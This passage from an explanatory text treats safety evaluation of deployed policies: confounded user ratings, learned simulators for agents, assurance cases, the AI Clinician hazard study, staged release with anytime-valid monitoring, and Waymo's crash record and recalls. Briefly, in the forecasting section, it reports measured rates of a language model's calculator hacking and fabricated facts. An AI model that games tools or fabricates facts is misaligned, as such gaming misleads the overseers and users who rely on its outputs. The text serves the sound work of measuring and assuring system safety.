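### When users choose the model

A grader can judge whether a reply is abusive, but measuring whether it helped requires users' own ratings, which usage logs often contain. Comparing models by their average rating is confounded if an unrecorded trait affects both which model people choose and how they rate it, as frailty affected both dose and outcome in the hospital example.

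Suppose half of all users are strict and half are lenient. Strict users approve of 50% of model A's answers and 40% of model B's, while lenient users approve of 90% and 80%. Both groups approve of A more often. But if 80% of strict users and only 20% of lenient users choose A, the logged approval rate is 58% for A and 72% for B. If the company assigned models at random, the rates would be 70% and 60%.

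Replaying prompts doesn't solve this problem, because nobody has rated the new replies. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show that a simulator and a small randomised experiment are enough together. In the experiment, the company assigns models at random and collects ratings. Let r*(x, m) be the average rating there for output m in context x. The value of model a in that context is then

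q(x, a) = average of r*(x, m) over the outputs m that model a generates for x

Random assignment makes the choice of model independent of the user's hidden traits. The model receives only the context as input, so those traits cannot otherwise affect its output. Within a given context, strict users are therefore no more likely than lenient ones to receive any particular output, and r* is free of the bias in the log. The simulator supplies the outputs for averaging r*.

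The proof requires the simulator to reproduce the model's real outputs. The experiment must also include the kinds of output the simulator generates, which is another coverage condition. Estimating an average for all users also requires the experiment's contexts to resemble those of the whole population. The result applies only to single replies, because in a longer conversation a user's hidden traits influence what they write next, which in turn affects the model's later outputs.

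None of this requires the confounded log, but adding it can reduce random error. Jin and Syrgkanis built a benchmark from news summaries and measured how far the recommended model's score fell short of the best model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised ratings and 2,000 logged ones, the shortfall was 0.0170 using only the randomised ratings and 0.0128 using the best method that included the log. With 200 randomised ratings, using only those ratings gave a slightly smaller shortfall than including the log (0.0121 compared with 0.0128).

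### Learned simulators for agents

Replaying one reply is a weak test of an agent whose success depends on a long series of actions. ADWM, a method from Liu, Xiong and colleagues, learns a model of the environment from logged sessions and runs the new agent inside it. The agent chooses an action, the learned model generates a compressed version of what the agent would see next, and the agent chooses again. A separate network predicts the rewards. ADWM generates each observation as a whole instead of token by token, so an early wrong word cannot distort the rest, but errors can still build up from one step to the next.

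ADWM also steers the generated observations towards situations in which the new agent's later actions are likely. This improved the rankings. On a simulated shopping task, removing the steering lowered the rank correlation with the true results from 0.90 to 0.30. But the steering is hard to justify in principle, because a real website's response to a click doesn't depend on what the visitor will do afterwards.

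Over six tests, ADWM's rank correlation averaged 0.82. Plain importance sampling averaged −0.61, so it tended to put the agents in the wrong order. But five of the tests had only five agents to rank, all versions of one agent that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. Telling these apart is much easier than comparing two good agents. With so few agents, the results are also uncertain, and one 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rank correlation does not measure whether the predicted values are accurate, and they give no bound on the overall error. ADWM might help a developer choose which agent to test first, but it can't show that an agent's failure rate is below a given limit.

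### What a track record can support

Deployment simulation, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists among the company's current methods, produces a forecast that the developer can check after release. The forecast depends on the sampled traffic and the test environment, but a confidence interval calculated from the simulated replies does not account for uncertainty from either.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts show how misleading such an interval can be. If the simulation used about 200,000 replies, roughly the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, the forecast for calculator hacking rested on about three cases. Its 95% upper bound would be about 4 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 35. For fabricated facts, the interval would be 112 to 143 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 322. Very rare behaviour can't be forecast this way because the sample will probably contain no cases, which is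 the situation the rule of three covers. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

A developer could widen each forecast according to past errors. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which is good enough for many decisions, but a safety guarantee depends on the largest errors. Forecasts for the same release share software and traffic, so it is safer to treat the 60 past forecasts as three independent tests, one per release. If the next release is no different in kind from those three, there is a 1 in 4 chance that its largest error will exceed all of theirs. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 past releases with comparable software and traffic.

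## What can a developer claim at release, and what must be checked afterwards?

At release, a developer must turn bounds and forecasts into a claim that other people can rely on, and someone must withdraw the claim if it stops being true. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with an *assurance case*, called a *safety case* when the claim is about safety. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, describes its safety case as a formal explanation of how it decides that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver.

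### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case consists of a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the insulin policy, the claim might be that severe hypoglycaemia occurs in at most 1% of episodes. The evidence might be a bound calculated from the logs, plus interviews with clinicians about how they chose doses. The developer must then argue that the bound applies to future patients, for example because the interviews revealed no important unrecorded influence on the dose. A good case also lists the conditions under which the claim no longer holds, such as a new feeding protocol, and names the person who checks for them.

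Suppose a valid analysis gives that 1% bound with δ = 0.05. A developer could report it in two ways.

A sound claim at release would be, "Under policy 2.1, severe hypoglycaemia occurs in at most 1% of drip episodes among adults like those this hospital treated in 2025. The method gives a false bound at most 5% of the time. The bound assumes that the records contain every factor that influenced both dose and outcome, that care is otherwise unchanged, and that nurses give the recommended dose."

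> *Unsound:* We are 95% confident that our dosing aid is safe for 99% of patients.

| Part of the claim | Sound wording | Unsound wording | What the unsound wording adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "severe hypoglycaemia", "episodes" | "safe", "patients" | All other harms, and patients with several episodes |
| Population | "adults like those this hospital treated in 2025" | "patients" | Children and other hospitals |
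| Policy version | "policy 2.1" | "our dosing aid" | Every later version |
| Confidence | "The method gives a false bound at most 5% of the time" | "95% confident" | A suggestion that this particular claim has a 95% chance of being true |
| Assumptions | Three, all stated | None | A claim that never lapses |

### The hazard study of the AI Clinician

A doctor can't tell from a claim about average return which dangerous decisions a policy might make. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, studied such decisions for the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy mentioned earlier. They followed AMLAS, an assurance method for machine learning, which traces each safety requirement to a hazard in the whole system. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous decisions, then counted them in 984,269 recorded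 decision points.

| Hazardous decision | Decision points where it could occur | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

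The test compared the clinicians' decisions with the AI Clinician's recommendations for the same recorded patients, over a range of blood pressure thresholds. The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous decisions in three of the four scenarios, but the difference was not significant in the third scenario, which had the fewest cases. The test treats decisions as independent although many concern the same patient, so its p-values are probably too small.

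Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, and the original policy recommended 20,079. The retrained policy recommended 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

They also used the logs to estimate each policy's value as 0 for the clinicians, 99.5 for the original policy and 90 for the retrained one. If survival scores 100 and death −100, as in the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, 99.5 would mean almost no deaths, which is hard to believe. The hazard counts are more credible because they require no importance weights or predictions of outcomes. Clinicians can also dispute the definition of a hazard.

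These definitions are open to reasonable dispute. If clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, many of them probably had a reason. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill in other respects, and acknowledged that some were probably near the end of life. Patients with certain brain haemorrhages may need unusually high blood pressure. So a policy that makes fewer "hazardous" decisions than clinicians isn't necessarily safer. The counts also cover only states that arose under the clinicians' care, so we can't tell from them how often the policy would lead patients into a hazardous state.

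### Staged release

A developer can observe the states a new policy reaches only by running it. In a *staged release*, the developer runs the policy on a few cases, stops if a rule fixed in advance detects too much harm, and otherwise expands to more cases. The off-policy evidence then has to justify only the first small stage. For a language model, deployment simulation can supply some of this evidence, and conformal policy control can limit how far the first version departs from the current one.

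Suppose the logs can show only that severe hypoglycaemia would occur in at most 5% of episodes, and the hospital wants a limit of 1%. The expected number of cases in a first stage of 40 episodes would then be at most two. Those 40 episodes could provide far more information about the new policy than the log does. In the earlier example with 10 decisions, where the new policy took action B half the time, about 1.1 million logged trajectories would be needed to match 40 on-policy ones. If the hospital also randomly assigns patients to the new policy or usual care, the comparison between the two is free of confounding.

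Some logs cannot justify even a small first stage of deployment. Steier recommends estimating the logs' coverage before release and, if it is poor, collecting more data instead of deploying the policy.

Early stages often include a human who can intervene. California's rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase. That is enough to expose common faults, but by the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash only rules out rates above 60 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 per million. The miles with a safety driver also measure the car and driver together.

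### Monitoring without inflating the error rate

The hospital will want to check the results after every episode. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level, repeated after each of ten equal batches of data, gives a false alarm about 19% of the time. An *anytime-valid* test at the same level, like the confidence sequences described earlier, keeps that rate at or below 5% however often the results are checked. Such tests usually track an *e-process*, which works like the gambler's wealth in that method.

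Suppose the claim is that harm occurs in at most 1% of episodes. The alarm test compares this claim with a harm rate of 3%, using a running score called wealth that starts at 1. Each harmful episode multiplies the wealth by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, and it is lower if the true rate is lower. So if the claim is true, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20, and the hospital can stop the release at that point with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

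The developer can use a second test to decide when to expand. Its null hypothesis is the opposite of the first test's, that the harm rate is at least 1%, and the bet is on a rate of 0.2%. A harmful episode multiplies the wealth by 0.2, and a harmless one by 0.998/0.99 ≈ 1.008.

| Harms in the first 100 episodes | Wealth in the alarm test | Wealth in the expansion test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 2.2 |
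| 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 35 (stop) | 0.0007 |

If the true rate is 3%, the alarm takes roughly 250 episodes on average to sound. The expansion test reaches 20 after 373 episodes without harm, compared with 299 for a fixed test, which checks the data only once, at the end. One harm would delay the expansion test by about 200 episodes, but would make the fixed test fail.

A long good record makes the alarm test slow to react. After 500 harmless episodes, its wealth is about 0.00004, and it would take at least 13 more harms to reach 20. The hospital should therefore start a new alarm test whenever the policy changes. It can also start new tests at regular intervals to catch gradual changes, provided it divides the 5% false-alarm probability among them. Every test has to wait for outcomes to be observed, so an alarm based on 90-day mortality comes three months late.

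### Waymo's record

Waymo's driving record shows how much on-policy data can establish. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but does not yet have enough miles to assess deaths separately.

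The benchmark uses police records from the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raised the benchmark to account for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used a different measure and older data. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four markets, but in Austin it found a higher rate than for human drivers.

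This is strong evidence for a claim about injury crashes on surface streets in those areas. It doesn't support a claim about freeways, which the benchmark leaves out because Waymo had too few freeway miles.

A serious problem appeared on freeways in April 2026, when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, records that Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on June 25. But the problem returned, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

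On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

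Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury, so a monitor that counted only injuries would have missed them all. Hazardous events such as entering a closed lane are more common than the injuries they may cause, so counting these events can reveal a fault sooner.

### What earlier versions' miles say about a new one

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software versions. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that it relies on separate tests and its safety case to judge each new version.

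The averages have been stable. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Waymo had 707 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark through March 2026, also an 82% reduction. Through June, it had 841 fewer. If Waymo did not revise its earlier counts, this implies a reduction of roughly 80% to 86% in the latest quarter alone.

An average can stay stable even when an update introduces a new fault. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus determined that they were in its way, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that this behaviour appeared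 only with that release. The miles driven with earlier versions, however many, therefore contained no examples of it. Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring on September 22 and finished installing a correction on November 17, by which time the cars had received 12 citations.

The corrected software was also a new version that needed its own evidence. A school district in Austin reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the correction.

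Even a small difference between versions leaves a large gap in the evidence. Suppose a new version would drive 99.9% of trips exactly as the old one did. By the earlier argument about close copies, the probability of an injury crash could rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 more injury crashes per million trips. But at Waymo's reported rate, a million five-mile trips would involve only about 3.4 injury crashes, so this limit is far too loose to be useful.

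Driving after release can quickly provide some of the missing evidence. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, or 16 million in four weeks. At the old rate, that would produce about 11 injury crashes. A rule that raises an alarm at 17 would give a false alarm about 5% of the time and detect a doubled rate about 85% of the time. Four weeks without a serious-injury crash would give an upper bound on the serious-injury crash rate of 0.19 per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 0.21, but would not show that the new version matches Waymo's past rate of 0.01. These figures assume that the whole fleet runs the same version for all four weeks.

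### What makes a claim lapse

Updating the software is one of several changes that can invalidate a claim.

| Change | Example | Why the old evidence may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or an update | A new prediction method in a car | The evidence concerns a different policy |
| New tools | A chatbot gains a web browser | The logs contain no browser actions |
| New users or places | A taxi service expands to freeways | The states and their frequencies differ |
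| People adapt to the policy | Nurses stop questioning its advice | The same recommendation has different effects |

People adapt to a policy after its release, which is easy to miss because the software stays the same. Suppose a dosing policy recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of episodes, and nurses at first reject 90% of those recommendations. Dangerous doses then reach patients in 0.1% of episodes. After a year of mostly good advice, the nurses reject only half of the dangerous recommendations, and the rate rises to 0.5%. A monitor that checks only the policy's recommendations would not detect this change.

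Regulators deal with some of these changes by requiring new evidence. Waymo needed a new approval to carry passengers in additional parts of California and to use a new vehicle. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) granted the approval in August after reviewing an updated safety plan. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. Updates that follow the plan do not need a new application, which allows regular retraining, but the plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer anticipated.

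When the evidence no longer covers some conditions, a developer can also stop using the system in them. After problems with flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It likewise first responded to the closed-lane incidents in November by taking its cars off freeways.

### Counting failures or ruling them out

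Some engineers would rather base a safety case on the system's structure than on counts of failures. Their strongest reason is that counting very rare failures takes too long, and a new version may require restarting the count. If a pump physically cannot exceed a certain rate, that limit applies to every version of the dosing policy, including future ones. Penalizing hazardous decisions during training does not impose such a limit. After retraining with penalties, the AI Clinician still recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, whereas a filter that blocked the four kinds of hazardous decision would have reduced the number to zero.

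A structural argument covers only the hazards someone has listed, and it depends on the system recognising them. A rule against entering construction zones fails if the car doesn't recognise the zone, which was one of the causes given in Waymo's recall report. The filter would also block the unusual treatments that some patients need, unless a clinician could override it. Statistical evidence can expose failures that nobody listed. Monitoring on real roads revealed the school bus fault, which came from an interaction between a sensible feature and a new prediction method.

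The two kinds of argument work best together, with a structural rule to prevent the worst outcomes and counts to test whether the rule works. Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 meets a closed lane, and a car always stays out of closures that it recognises. If the car recognises all of 300 staged closures, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1%, so it enters a closed lane on at most 1 trip in 100,000. Showing this by counting ordinary trips would take 300,000 trips without a failure. But the calculation holds only if the staged closures resemble real ones. In Phoenix the cars drove past ramp closure signs, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones, so a test with only one kind of closure could have missed the other problem.
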